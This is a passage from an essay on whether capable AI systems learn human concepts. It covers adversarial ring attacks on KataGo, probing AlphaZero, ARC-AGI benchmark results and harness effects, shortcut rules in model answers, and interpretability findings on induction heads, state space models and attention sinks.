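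In a ring, the total comes back to the stone where it started. Unless the network keeps track of which stones it has counted, it adds the same liberties again, so a ring with 12 liberties can seem to have 24. The ring would then look much safer than it is, which fits KataGo's misplaced confidence. Wu supports this idea by editing positions to break the ring while leaving the rest much the same, which makes the error go away. He gave his account, or something close to it, a probability of over 70%.

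Another commenter doubted that miscounting liberties was the only problem, and KataGo's inputs give some reason for doubt. They mark every stone whose group has three liberties or fewer, so the network has a correct count several moves before capture. If miscounting were the only problem, KataGo's confidence should usually fall earlier than it does. Perhaps the network gives the marked stones too little weight because it has already classed the group as alive.

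Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was closed in one and open in the other. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26. (A channel is one unit repeated at every point of the board.) Later training on ring positions changed those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. This is a useful clue to where the fault lies, but they found the fault by playing games.

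The forum discussion also considered whether any capable learner will converge on the same "natural" concepts. One participant thought KataGo was evidence against this, because Go has such simple rules and few concepts in it are clearer than liberties. Wu replied that the network could count liberties in two simple ways, one correct in every position and the other easier to compute. He estimated that large rings in real danger come up in fewer than 0.1% of games, so ordinary self-play did almost nothing to favor the correct method.

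### Three attempted repairs

In December 2022 Wu tried to address a possible lack of rings in KataGo's data by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions that contained them. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary almost stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of 400 games against a repaired network that used 4,096 playouts per move.

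Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair on later networks and tried two of their own. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the second, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. They had to train the transformer from scratch, and they estimated that it played at the level of top humans when using 32,768 playouts per move. After each repair, they trained a new attack.

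| Program attacked | Playouts per move | Games won by the new cyclic attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, with ring positions in training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with further positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Go program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs helped somewhat. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project, the December 2023 network lost only 27% of games to the same attack when it used 65,536 playouts. One new attack on the nine-round program won 81% of games at 512 playouts but only 4% at 4,096. But attackers needed only a fraction of the defenders' computation. The adversary that won 42% of games used about a quarter as much as the program it beat. The team also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 network. It would give away two stones for no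 reason, and the rule against repeating a position then stopped it from recapturing.

The transformer result counts against the narrow form of Wu's explanation, since a network without the neighbour-to-neighbour limit has the same weakness. Wu had said beforehand that he didn't know how a transformer would do. The shortage of rings in the data remains a plausible cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program that plays only against an equal with the same blind spots rarely has to face positions that both misjudge.

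These tests cover networks up to May 2024. KataGo's developers have since added transformers, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier networks, and began using them in the main training run in August 2026. Transformers may well make KataGo play better, but the vision transformer experiment gives little reason to expect them to fix the problem with rings.

KataGo is therefore good evidence that a system can greatly exceed human ability while lacking a correct version of a simple human concept. It is also evidence that the concept is valuable. The new attacks differed in the size of the ring and in the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person, because the same idea, that the opponent can capture a ring by filling its liberties, covers every variant. Training on one variant protected the network much better against that variant than against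 the next.

People who favour the training recipe can answer that nobody has yet tried a good enough one. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and that finding new attacks took up most of the computation in their nine rounds. They suggest generating attacks faster, or using training methods that keep a varied population of opponents. Neither requires anyone to explain liberties to the program. An obvious experiment for people who favour human concepts is to give the network the correct liberty count for every group, however large, as an extra input, which none of the three repairs did. If Wu is right about the miscounting, this should remove most of the errors. If it didn't, researchers would have to look for another cause.

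### Reading chess concepts out of AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing human games or being rewarded for playing like a human. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2021) tested whether its network nevertheless contained the concepts that chess players use. They trained probes on the network's internal activity at different stages of training, studied how its choice of openings developed, and had an expert assess its self-play games.

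For a concept with a numerical score, such as how exposed a king is, a simple probe has the form

predicted score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + ... + wₖzₖ + b

where the z values are the network's activity for one position and the weights w come from fitting the formula to positions with known scores. Fitting separate probes to networks saved at successive points in training shows when the concept becomes readable.

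Probes could accurately predict many human concepts from the trained network. Many of these concepts became predictable around the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing quickly, which McGrath and colleagues take as a sign of a critical period in which the program acquired much of its knowledge. The timing helps answer a common objection that a probe may compute a concept itself from raw information about the board. The board carries the same information throughout training, so if a concept becomes easier to predict, the improvement must be partly due to what the network has learned.

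The result goes against any strong version of the claim that capable systems will think in ways foreign to people. Silver and Sutton expect machines to find better ways of reasoning than human ones, yet a superhuman chess program trained on its own games contained many concepts that chess players would recognise. The probes could only find concepts that the researchers thought to look for, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is of this kind. Finding a concept with a probe also doesn't show that the network uses it to choose moves.

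KataGo's errors with ring-shaped groups suggest a further limit of probing. A probe that reads "this group is safe" from KataGo's network could agree with expert judgement in almost every position from ordinary games. Dangerous large rings appear in fewer than one game in a thousand, so the network's misjudgement of them would barely lower the probe's test score, even though it makes KataGo lose nearly every game to the adversary. Accurate decoding shows only that the network's concept agrees with the human one on the positions tested. Finding out whether they differ elsewhere requires searching for unusual positions, as Wang and colleagues did.

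In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that chess players do not already have and may lack words for. They developed a method for extracting such concepts from AlphaZero and chose chess puzzles to illustrate each one. Four top grandmasters studied this material, and all four got better at solving the puzzles. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain knowledge that people do not yet have, but that people can learn from it.

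This is encouraging for people who look inside networks, because the researchers found the concepts in the machine without having to name them in advance. It also somewhat weakens Lillicrap and Kording's point about games that nobody can summarise, since the grandmasters learned part of AlphaZero's chess without a compact description of all of it. But four players is a very small sample, and better puzzle scores may not lead to better tournament results. Because the method selects concepts people can learn, it also provides little evidence about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge they could never learn.

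The contribution of the extraction itself is harder to judge. Strong players improve by studying good moves from any source, and Go professionals have been studying programs' moves for a decade. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on Shin's match, told The Korea Times that without those years of training with AI, the match would have been difficult for a human even with three extra stones. To credit the extracted concepts, researchers would need to compare grandmasters who study them with equally strong players who spend the same time on AlphaZero's ordinary games.

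## ARC-AGI puzzles and basic human concepts

KataGo and AlphaZero could practise a single game for as long as their developers would pay for it. François Chollet, an AI researcher, wanted a test on which such practice would help much less. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it has not seen. He designed 1,000 puzzles by hand and called them the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI-1). He published 800 and kept the rest for testing.

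### A puzzle and the concepts behind it

Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, one before and one after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and only an exact match counts. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. In this made-up example, each digit stands for a colour and 0 is the background:

```
First example            Second example           Test
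2 2 2 0     0 0 0 0      0 4 0 0     0 0 0 0      0 0 6 6
0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
0 5 0 0  →  0 5 0 0      7 7 7 7  →  7 7 7 7      0 8 8 0
0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
0 0 3 3     0 0 0 0      1 1 0 0     0 0 0 0      1 1 1 1
```

Most people would see three objects in each grid and notice that the top and bottom ones disappear. In the test grid, this rule erases the 6s and the 1s and leaves the two 8s. The rule requires only the ideas of an object, a top and a bottom. It can't depend on size, because the smallest object remains in the first example and the largest in the second.

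Another rule, "keep the object with the highest digit", fits both examples and gives the right answer on the test, even though the digits are an arbitrary code for colours. If the 8s and 1s in the test grid swapped places, the two rules would give different answers.

Chollet took his basic concepts from core knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology associated with Elizabeth Spelke. According to this theory, people start life with a few systems for thinking about objects, agents and their goals, small numbers, and simple geometry. Chollet argued that a fair comparison between people and machines has to control for what each already knows, so he built the puzzles on these shared concepts and left out language and school knowledge. Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues give examples of such puzzles in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). One involves extending a diagonal line from an object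 to a boundary, another recognising a shape after it has been turned or reflected, and a third comparing quantities.

Chollet used human-level concepts to write the test, which leaves open whether a system needs them to pass it.

### Hand-written operations, small networks and large models

The most direct way to solve the puzzles is to build the concepts in. A programmer writes small functions such as "find the objects", "take the topmost" and "erase", and a search program tries combinations until one reproduces every example. A solution to the puzzle above would be

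erase(topmost(objects)), then erase(bottommost(objects))

ARGA, a program from 2023, works roughly this way. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) describes how it converts each grid into a graph of objects, then searches over filters that select objects and transformations that change them. The number of combinations grows quickly, with 100 functions giving 100 million possible sequences of four. Some later programs therefore use a language model or another trained network to suggest which combinations to try first. The search also can't solve a puzzle that needs an idea missing from its list of functions. Work on symbolic solvers continues, for example in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), which uses evolutionary search.

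Researchers first competed on the hidden puzzles in a three-month contest in 2020. Three years later, *The ConceptARC Benchmark* still described ARC as challenging for AI systems, including enormous language models. Learned systems then improved fast. According to Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, the winner of the 2024 contest solved about 54% of 100 private puzzles. It was a language model that its developers had trained further on altered copies of puzzles, and that went on training on each new puzzle's examples before answering. (If the altered copies are rotated or recoloured grids, as is common, this is a way to teach a network about symmetry through its data.)

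Soon afterwards, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, a general model that reasons at length before answering, scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort on a different set of 100 puzzles. People averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, which are somewhat easier. A year earlier, Mitchell (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, had found a large gap between GPT-4 and people on simpler puzzles of this kind. So far, these results fit Sutton's history, in which general learning methods overtake built-in knowledge.

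Factors other than size also help, though. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published in 2025, has about seven million weights and applies the same two layers to a puzzle repeatedly. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contests, gave her paper its first prize for 2025.

Mondorf and colleagues compared small and large models on 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "count". They trained the small networks from scratch on three examples of each puzzle, then tested every model on ten further grids per puzzle. The Tiny Recursive Model got 7.4% of the test grids right, and VARC, a vision transformer with 18 million weights, got 17.6%. The best large model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% without any training on these particular puzzles. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the small networks, because Mondorf and colleagues left out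 altered copies of the examples, extra training at test time and repeated attempts. But Qwen3-32B, which has more weights than Qwen3.5-27B, got only 10.5%, so differences in training must matter a lot too.

The same project used hand-written operations differently. Mondorf and colleagues generated their puzzles with a small programming language made up of layouts, selectors ("the objects inside the container") and actions ("recolour them"). They checked that it could express every puzzle in the original ConceptARC set. A hand-written vocabulary can therefore express the rules of these simpler puzzles, even if finding the right rule from three examples is much harder. The researchers used human concepts to produce the data, but trained the networks on the grids alone.

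### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

The 2025 contest used ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format. The best of 15,154 entries solved 24% of the private puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle, and the runner-up solved 16.5%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In a preliminary test by Beger and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 22.5% and 23.5% in two runs on the public puzzles. Higher scores are possible in both cases, since contest entries run under strict computing limits and GPT-5.2 used only medium effort. ARC Prize scheduled the announcement of its 2026 results for December 4, 2026.

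*ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) replaced the pairs of grids with small turn-based games. A player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The games still draw only on core knowledge. People can solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1% at launch.

On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same set of semi-private games. The scores differ because ARC Prize used a different harness for each. A harness is the software that passes each game state to the model and returns its moves.

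As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. It is the same for every company's models, so it allows a fair comparison. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model performs with the memory features its own developer built. For Astra, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

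| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each headline score is the best result on its harness, and the two come from different effort settings. At high effort, the gap is wider, at 54.8% against 99.9%. More reasoning generally helped on the Standard harness but made almost no difference on the other. The most likely explanation is that Astra could usually work out how a game worked, but its notes often didn't preserve something it needed later.

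About five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that the same two memory features tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model. Press reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected this comparison, including in its own coverage. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

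Neither memory feature contains any knowledge of objects, counting or symmetry, yet this engineering change to what the model could retain raised the score by tens of percentage points. People who favour work on general methods can fairly cite this result in their favour.

Astra's own notes, however, contain many recognisable concepts. One note records a turn number, the player's position, and that the player is carrying nothing and facing west. Another is a plan to lengthen one mechanism, retract a second and then shorten the first. In a separate test, where Astra could run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze and then added others for combat and moving patrols. Programmers used to write a single set of operations for all ARC puzzles, whereas Astra wrote a new set for each game. Nobody supplied these operations, but Astra had presumably learned from a great deal of human writing and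 code, so the concepts may still have come from people.

ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. With the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after machines could finish the games. It still does not call Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

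### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can get the right answer using the wrong rule, such as the highest-digit rule in the puzzle above. To measure how often this happens, Beger and colleagues in Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute gave three models 480 test grids from ConceptARC and asked each model for both the output grid and the rule in words. They compared these rules with ones that Moskvichev's team had collected from human participants.

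The researchers classified the rules by hand. An "intended" rule used the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. An "unintended" rule fitted the examples in some other way, and an "incorrect" rule did not fit them. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and produced the right answer, but it did not use the colour's position.

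The table covers models that received the grids as digits and could run Python code. The last four columns break down only the correct grids.

| Solver | Grids correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
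| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is less certain because nearly a fifth of people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding those rules, 91% of people's correct answers rested on the intended concept. If all the missing or unclear rules had been unintended or wrong, people would have done about as badly as o3. That seems unlikely, but a follow-up study could settle the question by asking participants to clarify their answers.

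People also saw coloured pictures while the models received digits, so people had no colour codes to exploit. Nobody has tested whether people given digits would take similar shortcuts. Beger and colleagues reply that they are challenging the common inference that a model with a high score on these digit puzzles has humanlike abstraction. That reply works, but it makes the human comparison weaker evidence that people and models think differently.

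When the models received pictures instead, they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. o3 produced 29.2% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule in 40.0% of cases. Gemini's figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models often had the right idea but could not carry it out, partly because they misjudged the size of the grid. Scores based on correct grids can therefore underestimate a model's grasp of a concept as well as overestimate it.

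Beger and colleagues found that the models' stated rules agreed with their grids in more than 90% of the cases examined. This makes the rules reasonable evidence of how a model reached its answer, although a model could still produce a grid in one way and describe it in another. The rules also varied from run to run. On 48 test grids that each model attempted three times, the rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. Across all of its settings with digits, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the 480 grids. It seems that o3 could find most of the intended concepts but did not reliably use them instead of a shortcut.

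Beger and colleagues also replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "@", which leaves every puzzle's logic unchanged. GPT-5.2's score on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles has fitted the model too closely to the usual digits, but strings of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to process. This preliminary test can't separate the two explanations, but under either one, part of the score depended on which symbols were used.

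### Testing one rule many times

A correct grid shows only that a solver's rule agrees with the intended one on that grid. KataGo's judgement of groups matched the human one in nearly every ordinary position but failed on rings. Testing each rule on more grids makes such failures easier to find, which is why Mondorf and colleagues used ten per rule.

Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. If the model had either grasped each rule perfectly or missed it completely, both figures would have equalled its average of 63%. For most puzzles it had something in between, such as a partial rule or a correct rule that it applied unreliably. Flawed puzzles are unlikely to explain much of this, because for 69% of puzzles each of the ten grids was solved by at least one model. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish a partial concept from a careless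 slip. *PotARCin*, a 2026 benchmark, tests each rule in more varied ways, with five uses that include defining it as a working program, and adds plausible but corrupted examples.

Mondorf and colleagues also recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity after it had read a puzzle's examples, and measured how often puzzles of the same type produced more similar activity than puzzles of different types. Chance would give 50%. At the layer where the effect was strongest, the figure was 73% for puzzles that shared an action, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 65% for puzzles that shared one of ConceptARC's concepts, such as "inside and outside". Matching the puzzles for visual similarity reduced the 73% figure by less than two percentage points. The model's representation therefore reflects some human-level concepts, though not mainly the ones the benchmark's designers used to sort the puzzles.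 Mondorf and colleagues did not change the activity to see whether the answers changed, so they can't say whether the model uses this representation to solve the puzzles.

Training VARC on 24 examples of each puzzle instead of three raised its accuracy from 17.6% to 77.4%, and the share of puzzles on which it solved all ten grids rose from 2% to 58%. With the extra examples, it outperformed every large model in the study. A rule such as "keep the highest digit" may fit three examples by chance but will rarely fit 24, so extra examples can largely substitute for a built-in concept of an object.

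For an engineer who can generate more examples, that may be all that matters. It matters much less by Chollet's definition of intelligence, because the original puzzles were meant to test how much a solver can learn from a few examples. People can learn from so few because they already have concepts such as "object" and "middle". Astra also used few actions in unfamiliar games, but ARC Prize's measure leaves out everything the model learned in training, which Chollet's definition would count.

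## Attention heads and the design of new architectures

Mondorf and colleagues studied how Qwen3.5-27B represents puzzles, but they did not use their findings to build a better solver. In 2019 Lillicrap and Kording wrote that methods for studying trained networks were still far from giving practitioners enough understanding to improve a network's performance. They said practitioners mostly looked at histograms of the units' activity to check whether training had stalled. Two discoveries about language models test that claim. One is how models copy text from earlier in a passage, and the other is why they give so much weight to the first few words.

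### What attention computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most large models are transformers, which use a step called attention to move information between tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head computes a query (what to look for), a key (what other tokens can find it by) and a value (the information to pass on). It then calculates

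score(i, j) = query of token i · key of token j / √d

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / sum over k of exp(score(i, k))

output(i) = sum over j of weight(i, j) × value of token j

Here d is the length of the query, and j and k run over token i and the tokens before it. The formula for the weights, called softmax, ensures that they are positive and add up to 1.

An attention head computes a score between each token and every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of scores. The model also has to store the keys and values of the whole text. Researchers have therefore spent years looking for designs that use less computation and memory but predict equally well.

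### Copying the token that followed last time

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a pair of heads that continue a repeated pattern. For example, a model might have read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where each word is one token.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it. The position of "sat" now also carries the information "comes after cat".
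2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the final "cat" that matches the key "comes after cat". Most of the weight goes to "sat".
3. The value from that position makes "sat" more likely as the next token. Once the model has produced "sat", the same steps lead to "on".

Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and makes that token more likely to be predicted next. Memorised phrases can't help with random tokens, so the test picks out heads that follow a general rule.

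Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. In the transformers they tracked during training, this ability improved abruptly when induction heads formed. When changes to the architecture made the heads form at a different point in training, the improvement moved too. Removing the heads from small models greatly weakened the ability. The researchers acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

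*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a direct test, in which the researchers set the output of every induction head to zero. Models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance at predicting artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse than before but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect.

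The mechanism also seems to have a short description. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proved that in a simplified transformer, training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights. In the paper's experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head. Lillicrap and Kording's compressibility argument doesn't rule out such a description, because the copying rule contains no facts about the world.

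### A copying test for cheaper models

State space models are one of the cheaper alternatives to attention. They read tokens in order and keep a summary of fixed size:

new summary = A × old summary + B × current token

In the versions available in 2022, the learned matrices A and B were the same at every step. These models did well on audio but poorly on language.

Fu, Dao and colleagues used two artificial tasks to find out why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). In the "induction head" task, a special marker appears once in a random sequence and again at the end, and the model has to give the token that followed it the first time. In the associative recall task, the model sees several pairs and then the first item of one of them, and has to give the second. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the correct answer is 2.

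| Two-layer model | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 (the new design) | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models could not remember what came right after some event or compare tokens at different positions, and they designed H3 to do both. One part of the layer keeps a record of the preceding tokens. If the sequence contains "a" followed by 2, a multiplication detects that the previous token was "a", and another part stores the 2. When "a" comes up again, a further multiplication lets the stored 2 through to the output. In *H3* (2023), a blog post about the project, the team describes using the synthetic tasks "as a guide".

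The new layer also improved predictions of ordinary text. Researchers measure this by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. At about 125 million weights, H3 scored 21.0, compared with 24.9 for S4D, 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 20.6 for a transformer.

A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers scored 19.6, better than the transformer. But a hybrid of Gated State Spaces and two attention layers scored 19.8, although Gated State Spaces alone had barely beaten chance on the induction task. Passing the copying tests therefore mattered much less once a model had a little attention, presumably because the attention layers could do the copying.

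### How much of the gap was recall

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, measured how much recall matters in real text. They trained 17 models with up to 1.4 billion weights and compared attention with gated convolutions, among which they include H3. In one of their examples, a text explains that "Hakuna Matata" means "no worries" and later repeats "Hakuna Matata means no". A model can predict the next word, "worries", by recalling the earlier passage.

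A token counted as a recall case if it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the text but was rare in the training data. Only 6.4% of tokens qualified, but they accounted for 82% of the average gap between gated convolutions and attention. For example, a gated convolution model called Hyena had an average error of 1.61 on recall tokens, against 0.77 for attention. The difference of 0.84, multiplied by 6.4%, is about 0.05, which was the whole gap between the two models. Recall explained less of the gap for the larger of two H3 models, at 66%.

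This was surprising because gated convolutions had passed the earlier recall tests. Those tests had a small vocabulary and required one recall at a fixed place, whereas real text often requires several at varying distances. Arora and colleagues wrote a harder test with many queries and proved that, to pass it, gated convolutions must get wider as texts get longer, while attention need not. Hazy Research's *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023) reports that the team "spent weeks iterating" on the harder test.

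The result suggested making the way a model mixes tokens depend on the text. Hybrids with sparse attention that did this closed 97.4% of the gap while using less computation than full attention on long texts. Larger models such as AI21's Jamba (2024) and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) also keep attention in a minority of their layers. That fits the finding about recall but doesn't show that the finding led to the design, since a developer could have arrived at the same mixture by trying different proportions of attention.

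Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made a state space model depend on its input without using attention at all. In its simplest form, their mechanism is

g = σ(w · x + b)

new summary = (1 − g) × old summary + g × x

where x is the current token. If g is 0.01 for a filler such as "um", the model keeps 99% of its old summary. If g is 0.99, the new token replaces almost all of it.

Gu and Dao write that they built on intuition from the induction head task and from selective copying, in which a model must reproduce certain tokens and ignore the irrelevant ones between them. Adding the mechanism to an otherwise unchanged network raised accuracy on selective copying from 18.3% to 97.0%. On the induction task, Mamba trained on sequences of 256 tokens and scored perfectly on sequences of about a million. By Arora and colleagues' standard, this test was easy, since it had a vocabulary of 16 tokens and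 required remembering only one of them. Mamba's results on real text are better evidence. It matched a strong transformer recipe at sizes up to about 1.3 billion weights and generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

### Why the first token gets so much weight

Researchers discovered attention sinks while working on a practical problem. A chatbot that runs all day can't store the keys and values of everything it has read, so an obvious solution is to keep only the most recent ones. Xiao, Tian and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-13B, a language model from Meta, in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). The model's perplexity on a book was 5,158, which is useless, when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, but 5.40 when it kept the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

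The researchers examined the attention weights of a smaller Llama-2 model and found that heads above the bottom two layers gave heavy weight to the first token regardless of its relevance. They attributed this to softmax, which makes the weights add up to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it. They call a token that receives this excess weight an attention sink.

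Suppose the first token has a score of 10 and 1,000 other tokens each have a score of 0. The first token gets exp(10) / (exp(10) + 1,000), or about 96% of the weight. If the chatbot drops that token, the others share the full weight, and each one's share rises 23-fold. A head that was contributing almost nothing now adds a lot of irrelevant information.

Xiao and colleagues found that the first four tokens mattered because of their position, not their meaning. When they replaced these tokens with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60, almost as good as with the original words.

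Their method, StreamingLLM, keeps four initial tokens along with the recent ones and needs no further training. It worked on texts of more than four million tokens and ran up to 22.2 times as fast as recomputing the recent window for each new token. The model still loses anything outside the window, so the method doesn't extend its memory. Xiao and colleagues report that NVIDIA, Intel and Hugging Face have included it in their software for running language models.

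They also tried changing the training. In one small model of 160 million weights, they put the same learned token at the start of every training text to serve as a sink. This model needed only that token and the recent text to reach a perplexity of 18.01. An ordinary model scored 18.49 with one initial token and needed at least two to reach 18.05. A third model used a softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator:

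weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / (1 + sum over k of exp(score(i, k)))

The weights can then add up to less than 1, so in principle a head needs no sink. But this model scored 19.90 with one initial token and still relied on several.

### Gated attention

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found a change that nearly removes the sinks. Their team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, compared more than 30 variants of attention. The best one multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1:

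gated output = output × σ(W × current token's activity)

An attention head with nothing useful to add can now close its gate instead of putting its attention weight on the first token. The table compares 15-billion-parameter models on perplexity and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Variant | Perplexity | MMLU | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 58.8% | 46.7% |
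| Gate on each number in a head's output | 5.761 | 60.8% | 4.8% |
| One gate for each head's whole output | 5.792 | 60.1% | 7.3% |
| Gate on the values instead | 5.820 | 59.2% | 29.7% |
| Output gate that never closes below one half | 5.900 | 60.1% | 45.1% |

The variant with one gate per head adds only 1.6 million weights, yet it improved perplexity more than adding 400 million weights elsewhere. The gate that can't close below one half achieved nearly half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity while barely changing the sink, so removing sinks can't fully explain why gating helps.

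Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gate's benefit to non-linearity. In ordinary attention, one matrix produces the values and another processes the head's output, with no non-linear function such as σ between them. The two matrices are therefore equivalent to a single matrix, which limits what the head can compute. Adding a gate between them removes this limit.

The gains were smaller in a longer run. In a 1.7-billion-weight model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, a gate lowered perplexity from 6.18 to 6.13 and raised the MMLU score by half a point. Gates also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, a 48-layer model failed to train without a gate but trained successfully with one.

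The gated and ungated models differed most when the researchers stretched them to handle longer texts than they had trained on. On a long-text benchmark at 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. Before the stretching, at 32,000 tokens, they scored 79.8 and 79.5. Qiu and colleagues suspect that attention sinks adapt badly to the stretching, but they have no rigorous explanation.

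### Inspection or trial and error?

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability researchers should judge their work by the decisions it makes possible. They count a finding as actionable if it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of goals outside interpretability. They say, for example, that induction heads directly influenced the design of Mamba.

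Gu and Dao's account suggests that induction heads had some influence on Mamba, but it's much less clear that they needed the idea to build it. Research on associative recall goes back at least to 1969, and another group had introduced selective copying under a different name in 2019. Recurrent networks used gates in the 1990s, and Gu and Dao describe the classical gate as a special case of their mechanism. Earlier researchers had also let part of a state space model vary over time. The main obstacle was computing such a model efficiently, and Gu and Dao made this easier with an algorithm suited to the memory of graphics chips. Someone who had never heard of induction heads could probably have arrived at a similar design, though perhaps later.

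The influence on H3 looks stronger, because its parts closely match the abilities that the copying tests showed were missing. *Zoology* is weaker support for looking inside networks, because Arora and colleagues found the gap by sorting the models' errors, which is a black-box method.

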